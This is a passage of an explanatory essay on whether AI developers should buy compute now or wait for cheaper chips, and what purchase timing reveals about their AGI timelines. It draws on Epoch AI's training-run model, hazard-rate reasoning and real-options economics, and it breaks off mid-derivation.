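# Buying AI compute now or waiting for cheaper hardware, under short and long AGI timelines

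## The decision to buy or wait, and what its timing might reveal

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need large amounts of computing power, or "compute". Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Newer accelerators do more computation per dollar, so a buyer who waits gets more compute for the same money but goes without it in the meantime. Whether waiting is better depends on when the buyer needs the results. For some buyers, the important date is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

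Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget, can spend it only once, and wants as much computation as possible before AGI arrives. Suppose also that the chip speed a dollar buys doubles every two years, a made-up rate that keeps the arithmetic easy. If the buyer expects AGI in three years, buying today gives three years of computing at today's speed, while waiting two years leaves one year at double speed, equivalent to only two years at today's. This buyer should spend the money almost immediately. If the buyer expects AGI in ten years, buying today gives ten years of computing at today's speed, while waiting six years leaves four years at eight times that speed, equivalent to thirty-two years at today's. This buyer should wait for most of the decade. An outsider who knew the purchase date could therefore make a good guess at when the buyer expected AGI.

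*The longest training run*, a 2022 paper by the research group Epoch AI, considered the same problem for a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It concluded that the best time to buy is a set interval before the deadline, and that the length of this interval depends only on how fast chips improve.

AI hardware improves in price-performance, the peak computing speed per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI measures this using one representative price for each chip and counts only the cost of the accelerator. Buyers also pay for a building, power and networking.

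The arithmetic also depends on a chip bought today still being worth running in ten years. A chip's useful life is the period over which it earns enough to justify running it, and accountants use the same term for the years over which they spread its cost. The IRS's *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* gives the example of a car-leasing company, whose cars reach the end of their useful lives when they are no longer profitable to lease, even if they still drive. If chips last five years by that test, the ten-year buyer who spends today gets five years of computing instead of ten. That strengthens the case for waiting for the ten-year buyer but changes nothing for the three-year buyer, whose chips would still be worth running throughout.

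### Commitment, delivery, first use and payment

Large chip purchases happen in stages, although we have so far treated payment, delivery and first use as simultaneous. The buyer commits when it signs an order or lease that it cannot cheaply cancel. Delivery may come months later, and first use later still if the building has no power yet. The buyer may pay before delivery, after first use or in between, often in instalments.

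Lead time is the delay between committing to capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a slightly broader definition, the time from planning a new model to deploying it. It estimates lead times of roughly zero for renting a modest number of GPUs, half a year for buying tens of thousands, one to two years for building a data center, and four to five years for building a cutting-edge chip factory from scratch.

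Because of these delays, a buyer who expects AGI in three years and commits to a new data center today would have only one or two years to use it before then. A new chip factory would open too late. So funding new factories is weak evidence that a buyer expects AGI in three years, unless the buyer wants the chips for use after AGI arrives.

The date a buyer commits to a purchase is the one that bears on its beliefs, because that is when it gives up the option to wait. That date is hard to see from outside. Public accounts mostly show capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of Microsoft's assets that companies often record this spending in the quarter when they pay for equipment rather than the quarter when they receive it. Tax rules use another date. Under the IRS guide, a machine enters service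 once it is ready for use, even if it stands idle, so one that arrived last year but became operational only this year entered service this year.

Leases pull the dates further apart. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reported in 2026 that Microsoft had begun to spread the cost of its data centers and offices over a longer period. This turned more of its future data center leases into operating leases, and its forecast of capital expenditure fell even though its plans were largely unchanged. Microsoft has also signed leases that have not yet begun. According to BTW Media, another trade outlet, the company has no right to use those assets yet, and the cash payments, the accounting entry and the start of service will each come at a different time. Anyone inferring a company's beliefs from a spending chart first needs to know which of these dates the chart shows.

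### Owning, renting by the hour and signing for years

A company that buys its chips commits to a date and a chip generation. But *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique of Epoch AI's model, points out that the company can keep using the chips, or rent them out, after the training run ends. Buying close to the deadline therefore wastes much less than the simple model implies.

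Renting by the hour lets a customer postpone the choice. According to the critique, if customers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best plan would always be to wait until the last possible moment and then spend the whole budget on the best hardware available. Neither of the two buyers would then spend anything today, and they would behave identically for almost three years. The critique calls this plan practically impossible, partly because a training run cannot spread over an unlimited number of chips.

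Small customers can get fairly close to renting compute only as they need it. *Agora* (2025), a proposal for a new way to price GPU use, surveyed ten cloud providers and found that per-second rental and other fine-grained charges were replacing flat hourly rental, mostly in self-serve offerings. As *Agora* acknowledges, list prices don't show how much money goes through these offerings. The quantities are also limited. Epoch AI describes providers that give users access to hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks to months, while some of the largest AI supercomputers contain hundreds of thousands.

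For capacity on that larger scale, a customer may sign a multi-year contract. This is a form of renting, but it commits the customer much as buying would, because the customer promises up front to make years of payments, possibly for machines the provider has yet to install. The provider keeps the risk of owning aging chips when the contract ends. A customer who wants to keep some of the choice open can sign for a smaller amount and add more later. Epoch AI expects investors to behave this way, scaling up in steps and checking the returns after each one.

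The company that buys AI chips may not be the one that uses them, which affects whose beliefs a purchase could reveal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cloud company that orders chips for a customer who has already signed for them needs to believe that the customer will pay, but it needs no opinion about AGI. Renting also affects where spending appears in company accounts. Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that when the largest technology companies buy computing services from specialist data center firms, they record the payments as operating expense rather than capital expenditure.

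### What the buyer wants the compute for

The buyer in the opening example wanted computation before AGI and did not say why. The reason changes what the purchase date means.

Some compute earns revenue now by running today's models for paying customers. If a chip can earn back its cost from those customers well within its useful life, the buyer should get it now, whether AGI is three years away or ten. The date of such a purchase is therefore weak evidence about AGI timelines.

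Other compute goes into research that brings AGI nearer. Most of it is used for work other than the final training run, including experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The opening example does not fit this case, because it treated the arrival of AGI as a deadline set by somebody else. In the formal model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), research speeds up with the compute a lab devotes to it and with the capability of the AI doing the research, so buying compute moves the date. A buyer who thinks AGI is ten years off at the present pace might buy heavily today to make it seven, which would be an early purchase by someone with long timelines.

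Some compute is bought to run AGI once it exists. These chips aren't needed until AGI arrives, and any delivered early will be older and worse value than those on sale by then. A buyer who expects AGI in three years should therefore want delivery in about three years, which with a two-year lead time means signing a year from now. A buyer who expects it in ten years should sign in eight. The signing date closely tracks the buyer's timeline, though even the three-year buyer has no reason to stockpile these chips today.

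An outsider usually cannot tell these purposes apart, because one chip can serve all of them in turn. Even the buyer may not know in advance how the chips will be used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a company first decides how much compute to get, and customer demand then determines how much remains for research. The purposes also depend on one another, since a lab with no customers could not pay for the next year's compute.

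### The inference from dates to beliefs

If a buyer's belief about when AGI will arrive changes the best date to buy, then the date the buyer commits is evidence of that belief. Front-loading, or ordering or building capacity earlier than present use requires, would suggest short timelines (AGI within about three years), while holding back would suggest long ones (about ten years or more). But with lead times of a year or two, every growing company has to order somewhat ahead of its needs, so only the part of an early order that goes beyond this could be evidence of the buyer's timeline.

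People have drawn the inference in both directions. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why someone who expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years (a higher bar than AGI as defined above) was not buying as much compute as possible. He said that buying less "seems rational if you have more moderate timelines". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly argued that the management of Alphabet, Google's parent company, probably did not expect transformative AGI by 2043, because Alphabet had plenty of cash and could easily have hired more AI researchers or moved more engineers to AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter's figures show that Alphabet's capital expenditure has since multiplied. Anyone who found the 2023 argument persuasive should now treat that increase as evidence for shorter timelines.

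How strongly the timing of an order indicates a buyer's timelines depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose nine in ten buyers with short timelines would order early, and eight in ten buyers with long timelines would too. An early order is then only 1.125 times as probable under short timelines, so an observer who started at even odds should raise the probability that the buyer has short timelines to about 53 percent. A late order would be stronger evidence. It is half as probable under short timelines as under long ones, so the same observer should lower that probability from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

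The timing of a purchase can reveal a buyer's beliefs about AGI timelines only if the best date to buy differs noticeably between short and long timelines. It may not differ at all for compute when revenue from current customers covers its cost. The buyer's uncertainty also matters, not just the date they expect AGI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, originally assumed a planner who knows exactly how investment in compute turns into automated work. According to its documentation, uncertainty about this can make investment more cautious and reduce the total. Two buyers whose best guess is three years could still order very different amounts if one is much less sure.

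Optimism about technology can even delay a purchase. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when the system installed today would capture only a small share of later improvements. A chip bought today gains almost nothing from improvements in its successors. The result applies only partly to compute purchases, because Tewari's firm is not buying chips and has no AGI deadline. Still, a buyer who expects rapid progress in both AI and hardware has reasons to buy now and reasons to wait.

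Anyone inferring a firm's AGI forecast from when it buys compute must also consider whether other motives would lead it to buy at the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats investment by large technology firms as an implicit forecast of AGI, which it defines by the ability to do most economically valuable work rather than nearly all intellectual work. The report also gives reasons for caution. A firm may spend because it is unwilling to let a rival reach AGI first, however likely it thinks AGI is. The market also consists of a few very rich companies that have few comparably attractive investments.

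Economists know that it is hard to infer people's beliefs and aims from their choices alone. Manski (2004) illustrates this in *Measuring Expectations* with a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Experimenters had taken the common offer of an even split as a sign that people value fairness. Manski gave the proposer one of two aims, selfish or strongly fair, and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six combinations produced an even split, including at least one with each aim. An early chip order is ambiguous in the same way, because the buyer might expect AGI in three years or might not expect it that soon but fear a shortage.

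Inferring what a firm believes from its order therefore requires an assumption about its motives. Wachter and Wachter explicitly assume that firms maximize their value and that the last dollar they invest just breaks even. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 to justify the investment projected through 2027. This is an estimate of how large a payoff firms expect. It doesn't give a date for AGI, and it would change if the firms were spending out of fear of one another.

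Some buyers may not time their purchases at all. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used a GPU about two and a half years out of date, which seems unlikely if buyers were carefully waiting for better chips. The study dates from 2023, and companies probably give more thought to the much larger orders they place today.

Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities as well as observing their choices. The heads of AI companies publicly give dates for AGI, but their audience includes the investors who pay for the chips.

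## Models with a known deadline

Well before AI chips existed, people with long calculations to run had to choose between starting now and waiting for a better machine. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the answer for scientific computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). The paper is partly a joke, with "slacking" meaning going to the beach while computers get faster, but its mathematics is sound, and Epoch AI's rule for AI training runs is the same as theirs.

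### Waiting to start a long calculation

A researcher has money for one computer, and a calculation that would take N months on the best machine the money buys today. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's Law. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes this many months from today:

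s + N / 2^(s/18)

Waiting one month delays the start by a month but gives the researcher a machine about 1/26 faster. If a job would take N months on today's machine, the faster one cuts the running time by about N/26 months. Waiting therefore finishes the job sooner only if N is greater than 26, and shorter jobs should start at once. The exact threshold is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is the number of months in which speed grows by a factor of 2.72. Gottbrath and colleagues named it the critical timescale.

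For a longer job, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the number of months the job would take on today's machine. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is one year, after which machines are 1.59 times as fast and the job needs only 26 months. It finishes 38 months from today, 3.25 months sooner than if the researcher had started immediately. The researcher could wait about 26 months and still finish no later than by starting today. The savings grow quickly with the size of the job. One that would take ten years on today's machine should start in 3.3 years and will finish 5.5 years from now.

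If a job of any size would take more than 26 months on the machines now on sale, the researcher gains by waiting until a new machine can run it in 26 months.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same 26-month threshold from a race between two research groups. One buys the fastest computer available and starts immediately, while the other waits for a faster one. If the calculation would take five years on the first group's machine, the second group does best to wait 1.8 years. It then finishes four years from the start of the race, a year before the first group. If the calculation would take less than 26 months, the first group wins. Frenkel concluded that it makes no sense to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years, but warned that the analysis is very oversimplified and that Moore's Law will fail at some point.

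Both derivations leave out the work of keeping machines running. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 thesis about stars that relied on a purpose-built computing cluster, described the 26-month rule and also recommended fewer machines with better parts, because cheap hardware takes a lot of time to repair. It proposed budgeting time as well as dollars.

### The best date to buy before a deadline

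The researcher in these examples wants to finish a fixed amount of work early, whereas the AGI buyer wants to get as much computation as possible done by a fixed date. *The longest training run* solves the buyer's problem with a derivation of only a few lines.

Let H(S) be the price-performance of chips on sale at date S, and suppose it grows at a continuous yearly rate g, so that H(S) = H₀e^(gS), where H₀ is price-performance today. Chips bought at S run until the deadline T, which is T − S years. Each dollar therefore yields

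H(S) × (T − S)

of computation. The first factor rises as the buyer waits and the second falls. To find the best date, differentiate with respect to S:

gH(S)(T − S) − H(S) = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

On the left, the first term is the computation gained by getting a slightly better chip, and the second is the computation lost because the chip starts slightly later. They balance when g(T − S) = 1, or

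T − S = 1/g

The best purchase date is therefore T − 1/g. The expression in square brackets is positive before that date, so waiting still helps, and negative after it, so the buyer has waited too long. If the deadline is less than 1/g away, the buyer should buy today.

If chips get faster by a thirtieth each month, a buyer with 60 months until the deadline gains about 3.3 percent in speed by waiting one more month and loses about 1.7 percent of the remaining time. With 30 months left the gain and loss are equal, and with 15 months left the loss is twice the gain.

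The best purchase date doesn't depend on H₀ or the size of the budget. A rich company and a poor one with the same deadline should buy on the same date, so in this model an outsider can infer a buyer's timeline from the date of an order but not from its size. If the buyer waited, the outsider can add 1/g to the purchase date to get the buyer's expected deadline. A purchase made today shows only that the buyer expects AGI within 1/g years.

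In 2022 *The longest training run* used a growth rate g of 0.281, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.46 years and makes 1/g about 3.55 years. Chips have improved faster since. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. That is a continuous rate of about 0.40 (the natural logarithm of 1.49), which makes 1/g about 2.5 years.

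### AGI in three years and in ten

With g at 0.40, the buyer who expects AGI in three years should wait six months, and the buyer who expects it in ten years should wait seven and a half years. The table shows how much computation each buyer gets from buying at various dates. One unit is the computation that today's chips, bought with the same money, would do in a year.

| Purchase date | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years |
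|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| In 6 months | 3.05 | 11.6 |
| In 1 year | 2.98 | 13.4 |
| In 2 years | 2.23 | 17.8 |
| In 5 years | – | 36.9 |
| In 7.5 years | – | 50.2 |
| In 9 years | – | 36.6 |

The three-year buyer gains about 2 percent by waiting the ideal six months, which is too little to matter. Buying at any time in the first eleven months does at least as well as buying today. Within that range, a discount, a delay in finding a building or slow board approval could easily decide the date, so an outsider should not infer anything from it.

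Waiting matters much more for the ten-year buyer, who gets five times as much computation by buying after 7.5 years as by buying now. The exact date matters less, because buying anywhere from about year 6.2 to year 8.5 still yields at least 90 percent of the maximum computation.

Between these two cases, the loss from buying immediately grows gradually as the timeline lengthens. A buyer with a five-year timeline who spends the money today gets 74 percent of the best possible total. That share falls to 50 percent at 6.7 years and 20 percent at ten. So if this model describes buyers, an immediate purchase is good evidence against a ten-year timeline but weak evidence about whether the timeline is three years or five.

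If chips last only five years, waiting 7.5 years yields about ten times as much compute as buying today. The best purchase date stays the same, because a buyer with a ten-year deadline needs the chips only for the last 2.5 years. If chips lasted less than 2.5 years, the best date would be exactly one chip lifetime before the deadline, since chips bought earlier would stop running before the end.

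The growth rate matters more. The 90 percent confidence interval around Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year is 36 to 66 percent, so 1/g is 3.3 years at the slowest growth rate and 2.0 years at the fastest. The three-year buyer should buy now at the slowest rate, but at the fastest it should wait a year and gains 11 percent more computation. The ten-year buyer should wait at least 6.7 years in either case, and gets from 2.6 to more than eleven times as much computation as it would by buying now.

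The formula treats improvement as smooth, but chips improve in steps, when a new generation goes on sale. *The longest training run* argues that steps would shift the best date by a few months at most. That matters little to a ten-year plan, but for a buyer with three years left, the next launch may matter more than the average trend. Waiting six months uses up a sixth of this buyer's computing time, so a chip due in six months must offer at least 20 percent more speed per dollar to make up for the delay. If it offers twice the speed per dollar, the buyer ends up with 67 percent more computation than by buying now. If no new chip appears, the buyer ends up with 17 percent less.

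In *37*, a podcast interview with Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla, Filan (2024) called the general effect a reverse interest rate, because money spent on compute is more useful later than now. Interest on the unspent money strengthens the effect slightly. At 4 percent a year, the best time to buy moves from 2.5 years before the deadline to about 2.3.

### Owning the most compute on the day AGI arrives

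A buyer who wants chips only to run AGI once it exists has no use for them before then. Such a buyer is maximising only H(S), so it is best to buy as late as lead times allow.

Assume a two-year lead time and that buyers receive the generation of chips on sale when they sign. The three-year buyer will then own 49 percent more capacity when AGI arrives if it signs in one year instead of today. The ten-year buyer will own about 24 times as much if it signs in eight years instead of today. A short timeline alone therefore does not imply buying now. Under the first aim, the three-year buyer could buy today and lose almost nothing, but under the second it would give up a third of the capacity it could have had.

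The terms of the contract can weaken this conclusion. If the buyer commits a sum of money now but can choose the newest chips at delivery, signing early doesn't lock them into older hardware, though they still give up the option to change plans.

Most buyers would want to use compute both before and after AGI arrives. If a buyer values a further w years of use after AGI as highly as use before it, each dollar is worth H(S) × (T + w − S), which is the original problem with a deadline w years later. A buyer who expects AGI in three years and counts two years of use afterwards should therefore act as if the deadline were five years away. It should wait 2.5 years and buy six months before AGI, which gives it 36 percent more from each dollar than buying today. A buyer who values the years after AGI more than the years before it should wait longer.

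An outsider who sees this buyer hold back and applies the simple formula would conclude that it expects AGI in five years, when it actually expects it in three. The error can be larger for a company that expects AGI to be very valuable to run, because it has the most reason to save its money for the chips on sale when AGI arrives. These results are less reliable if price-performance stops growing at 0.40 in the year before AGI, which may happen because every other buyer who expects AGI will want the same chips.

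### Budgets, algorithms and upgrades

*The longest training run* is about the length of training runs, and most of it covers improvements other than better chips that also happen while a developer waits. All of these improvements change the best length of a run, but only some change the best date to buy hardware.

Budgets were growing much faster than price-performance when Epoch AI wrote the paper. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Better chips accounted for 0.281 of that rate, and rising spending for the remaining 1.03 or so. A developer that can buy only once, at the start of the run, gains both a larger budget and better chips by waiting. The two rates therefore add, and the best run length falls from 3.6 years to 1/1.31 years, or about nine months.

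Better algorithms work the same way if the developer has to fix its training method at the start. The paper used an older estimate that the compute needed to reach a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding this to the rate for chips gives a best training run length of 1.2 years, and adding the rate for budgets as well shortens it to 6.5 months.

However, a developer may not have to buy everything at the start, because it can save its progress, add new chips and continue. *The longest training run* models this by letting the developer spend its accumulated money at the start date S and then spend all new money as it arrives. The total computation is the work done by the first purchase plus the work done by all later ones. Postponing the start makes the first purchase larger, because more money has come in, and reduces later purchases by the same amount.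 The growth rate of the budget cancels out, and the best length is again 1/g, or 3.6 years.

Applied to a growing company rather than a single run, the same approach implies that the company should save its income until 1/g years before the deadline, spend all its savings on chips, and then spend new income on chips as it arrives. With g at 0.40, a company that expects AGI in three years would save for six months, and one that expects it in ten years would save for seven and a half years. This rule is hard to apply to a real AI company because income in the model arrives whether or not the company owns any chips, while a company that sells AI services needs chips to earn its income.

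In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, that combines later purchases with better algorithms. The developer can upgrade its hardware during the run but keeps the training method it started with. Solving the equation numerically gives a run length of 10.2 months. This is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer who can buy only once, because the developer no longer has to delay the start to use money that arrives later. With a fixed budget the figure is 1.2 years. A growing budget shortens it because most of the computation comes late in the run, so a developer who starts later loses little computation and gets a better algorithm for all of it.

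| What improves during the wait | Best length of a training run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budget, with purchases during the run | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with purchases during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budget, with a single purchase | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with a single purchase | 6.5 months |

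The conclusion of *The longest training run* still gives 2.5 months as its lowest figure. That number comes from an error in the last of these cases. Epoch AI corrected the error elsewhere in the text in 2023.

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation for chips and algorithms with newer estimates. It estimated that algorithms were improving threefold a year and hardware price-performance by 35 percent a year. These rates give a best training run length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and are the source of the commonly quoted nine-month limit. Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips mid-run.

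The best run length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on large language models, collects three estimates of how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given result. The estimates are eight months, seven and a half months, and six months, the last from Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year. If hardware improves by 35 percent a year, the best run length is nine months at the slowest of these rates and about seven at the fastest.

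The nine-month figure should not be used to decide how long before AGI to buy chips, because a training run in the model keeps the method it started with, whereas chips a company already owns can run next year's algorithms. For a buyer who wants chips for many successive projects, better algorithms still favour waiting somewhat, because an hour of computing achieves more late in the period than early on. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, the chips use each improvement as it appears, and g is 0.40. The best time to buy is then 1.2 years before AGI. The buyer with three years until AGI should therefore wait 1.8 years, which yields 56 percent more useful computation than buying today.

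That is a much stronger reason to wait than the 2 percent from better chips alone. But the calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of experiments. A lab that finds better algorithms by running experiments on its own chips loses some of that progress by waiting. How much it loses depends on whether the ideas come mainly from its own work or from the rest of the field, and the formula cannot determine which.

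*The longest training run* argues that uncertainty about the pace of progress also favours shorter runs. It borrows from portfolio theory the idea that someone unsure of the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. Hardware failures are another reason to keep runs short. In 2022 Meta's engineers reported that they could not train a large model on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

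Renting almost removes the trade-off, because a given sum buys the same number of accelerator-hours whether the renter uses a few chips for years or many for a week. A customer who can rent freely therefore does best to wait until the last moment. For this reason, *The longest training run* predicts that its model will not apply to a rented run that needs only a small part of the available capacity. A long contract for a larger amount brings the trade-off back.

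### Do developers plan this way?

The 2023 critique of Epoch AI's model found that training runs used rather old chips, and it also tested whether developers face the trade-off at all. It covered 95 runs from a dataset of 746 entries, most of which did not record the run's length.

The longest of these runs took six months, which exceeded the lowest limit then derived from the model (5.4 months) but was consistent with all the others. This is weak support for the model, because many other explanations would also predict runs this short.

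The tests of how developers choose were less favourable. If developers traded running time against better chips, longer runs should have used worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year. The critique found this relationship only in 2016, for which it had four runs. The chips were 2.54 years old on average, which roughly halved the computation per dollar compared with the best hardware on sale. The results were the same for runs of more than 100 hours and for those that used the most compute, except that the chips in the high-compute runs were even older, at three years.

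The trade-off is missing because new chips come out every year or two, while most training runs last weeks or months. A developer who delays a two-month run by a few weeks will usually find the same chips on sale. This is consistent with the model's critical timescale of 3.6 years for hardware, since a two-month run is far too short for better chips to be a reason to shorten it.

The age of the chips is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a company that always buys the newest chips and uses them evenly over five years will train on chips that are, on average, two and a half years old. A developer can therefore time its purchases carefully and still train on old chips. Testing whether it did so would require knowing how old the chips were when it bought them, which was not measured in the critique.

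Its other evidence came from asking people, though many developers did not answer or said they could not share the information. The most detailed replies came from members of the online community of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. They said that researchers do not generally plan around future hardware and algorithms, because both improve in jumps that are hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which lengthened the run. The critique concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and with 85 percent confidence that this would remain true.

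The second figure deserves less weight than the first because the respondents trained small models and had less at stake than the companies placing orders today.

Sevilla replies that the limit can hold even if nobody plans around it. Many labs start training runs at different times and for their own reasons, which makes this a version of Frenkel's race with many more competitors. In any given quarter, the model trained with the most compute will tend to come from the lab whose run happened to be closest to the best length, and labs that trained for much longer will be outclassed. Sevilla told Filan that anyone who planned a ten-year run would lose badly to people who started in its last year with better chips and algorithms.

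Sevilla's example was the sequencing of human DNA, in which a project with better technology began about eight years after another and finished its first draft at about the same time. Sevilla said the later project overtook the earlier one, which overstates the result, but the comparison mostly holds.

Sevilla also accepts that developers in practice mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that training times for the largest language models had grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, developers who want more compute for a single run would have to use more chips at once.

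The reply is a reasonable defence of a limit on run length, but it does not help anyone infer a company's beliefs from its purchases. Competition can remove ten-year training runs from the frontier even if no developer has thought about when to start.

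## Models with an uncertain AGI date and with rivals

Under the fixed-deadline rule, a company buys compute about 2.5 years before AGI arrives. But no real buyer knows when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in three years may think it could come next year or in ten. Other companies are also deciding when to buy, and their choices affect how much a buyer loses by waiting.

### A constant chance of AGI each year

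The simplest way to model an unknown date is with a constant hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The average wait for AGI is then 1/λ years. A buyer who sets λ at 0.1 expects to wait ten years, and if five years pass without AGI, still expects to wait another ten. The derivation that follows is original, but it extends the formula in Epoch AI's *The longest training run*.

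Suppose the buyer plans to buy chips at date s, and that computation is useful only until AGI arrives. By then the same money buys e^(gs) times today's speed. The chance that AGI has not yet arrived is e^(−λs), and if it has not, the chips will run for 1/λ years on average. Multiplying the three gives the expected computation, in units of what today's chips would do in a year:

e^((g−λ)s) / λ

If λ is larger than g, this falls as s grows, so the buyer should buy now. If λ is smaller than g, it rises without limit, and waiting another year is always better than buying. A buyer who earns interest at rate r on unspent money should compare λ with g + r.

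With g at 0.40 and no interest, the switch from buying now to waiting comes at an expected arrival of 2.5 years. This matches the fixed-deadline rule, but 2.5 years is now the mean of a wide spread of possible dates. A buyer with that expectation thinks AGI has a 33 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 37 percent chance of not arriving within two and a half years.

The buyer who expects AGI in three years has a λ of 0.33, just below the value above which buying now is better, and gains about 7 percent in expected computation by waiting a year. The buyer who expects it in ten years gains 35 percent. A year later, each would gain the same percentage by waiting again, so neither ever buys.

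### Why "wait for ever" is an artefact

If the ten-year buyer plans to buy in thirty years, its expected computation is about 8,000 times what it would get by buying today. But there is a 95 percent chance that AGI arrives first and the money buys nothing useful. The expected value is high only because the formula multiplies the remaining 5 percent chance by a 160,000-fold improvement in chips. A trend in chip prices is not reliable that far ahead, and few companies would risk their budget on a 5 percent chance.

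The constant hazard rate is part of the problem, because it means that the average time left until AGI never falls. A more general rule drops that assumption and compares the gain from a short delay with the loss. The delay improves the buyer's chips by g times its length, and the buyer benefits from that improvement for as long as the chips run, but it loses the use of them during the delay. The buyer should therefore wait while the average time left until AGI is more than 1/g, which is 2.5 years here, and buy when it falls to that level. This is the same as the fixed-deadline rule when the deadline is known. If the hazard rate is constant, the buyer should buy either immediately or never, because the average stays the same.

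If the buyer thinks AGI is equally likely at any moment in the next six years, the average time left is three years today and falls to 2.5 years after one year. The buyer should purchase then, which gives 4 percent more expected computation than buying today. If AGI is equally likely at any moment in the next twenty years, the average time left starts at ten years and falls to 2.5 only in year 15. Buying then gives 25 times as much expected computation as buying today, but there is a 75 percent chance that AGI arrives before the purchase. A buyer who knew that AGI would arrive in exactly ten years would wait only 7.5 years. Uncertainty about the date lengthens the wait here because most of the expected computation comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives late and the best chips have time to run.

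Many people think AGI will come within a few years or, if current methods stall, not for decades. This implies a hazard rate that rises and then falls. They have good reason to buy while the rate is well above 0.40, but a buyer who maximises expected computation would still be tempted to wait decades for chips thousands of times better. A falling hazard rate produces a sensible buying date only if the buyer gives less weight to such extreme outcomes.

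Diminishing returns make the best wait finite, even with a constant hazard rate. Suppose the buyer values each doubling of computation equally, and that buying today is worth three doublings compared with never buying. The best wait is then the expected time to AGI minus the time chips take to improve by three doublings, which is 5.2 years at the current rate. A buyer who expects AGI in three years should therefore buy now, and one who expects it in ten years should wait 4.8 years.

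*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on charitable funding, models a donor who decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to leave invested. The model assumes diminishing returns and a hazard rate of AGI that rises and then falls. The donor does best by spending nothing while AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, spending fastest around the median date, and slowing down if that date passes without AGI. If the median date is a century away, the donor spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year.

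Revenue is another reason not to wait forever. Suppose a chip lasts five years and its hourly earnings fall as fast as new chips improve. The chip repays its price if its earnings after running costs start at 46 cents a year per dollar of that price. A buyer who can earn that much, from its own customers or by renting the chip out, has no reason to wait, because it can spend the recovered money on newer chips.

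### The option value of waiting

In the models so far, a waiting buyer learns only whether AGI has arrived. A real buyer also learns whether customers want its product and whether larger AI models are still improving. The option value of waiting is what a buyer gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now earns $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it forgoes the first year's sales but avoids having spent $800 on a factory worth $550 if the price falls. This plan is worth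 $386 today, $86 more than building now, and that difference is the value of being able to wait.

The firm would build immediately if the factory cost less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. The example also depends on the firm being unable to get its money back. Pindyck points out that a steel plant can only make steel, so when demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. AI chips are similar. Their owner can rent them out if its own plans fail, but if the plans failed because demand for AI collapsed, rents will have collapsed too.

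McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the general problem, in which the value of a project drifts up and down at random and the firm may start it at any time. The firm should wait until the project is worth a certain multiple of its cost. If the firm expects no growth in the project's value on average, the multiple is b/(b − 1), where b is the positive solution of

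½σ²b(b − 1) = ρ
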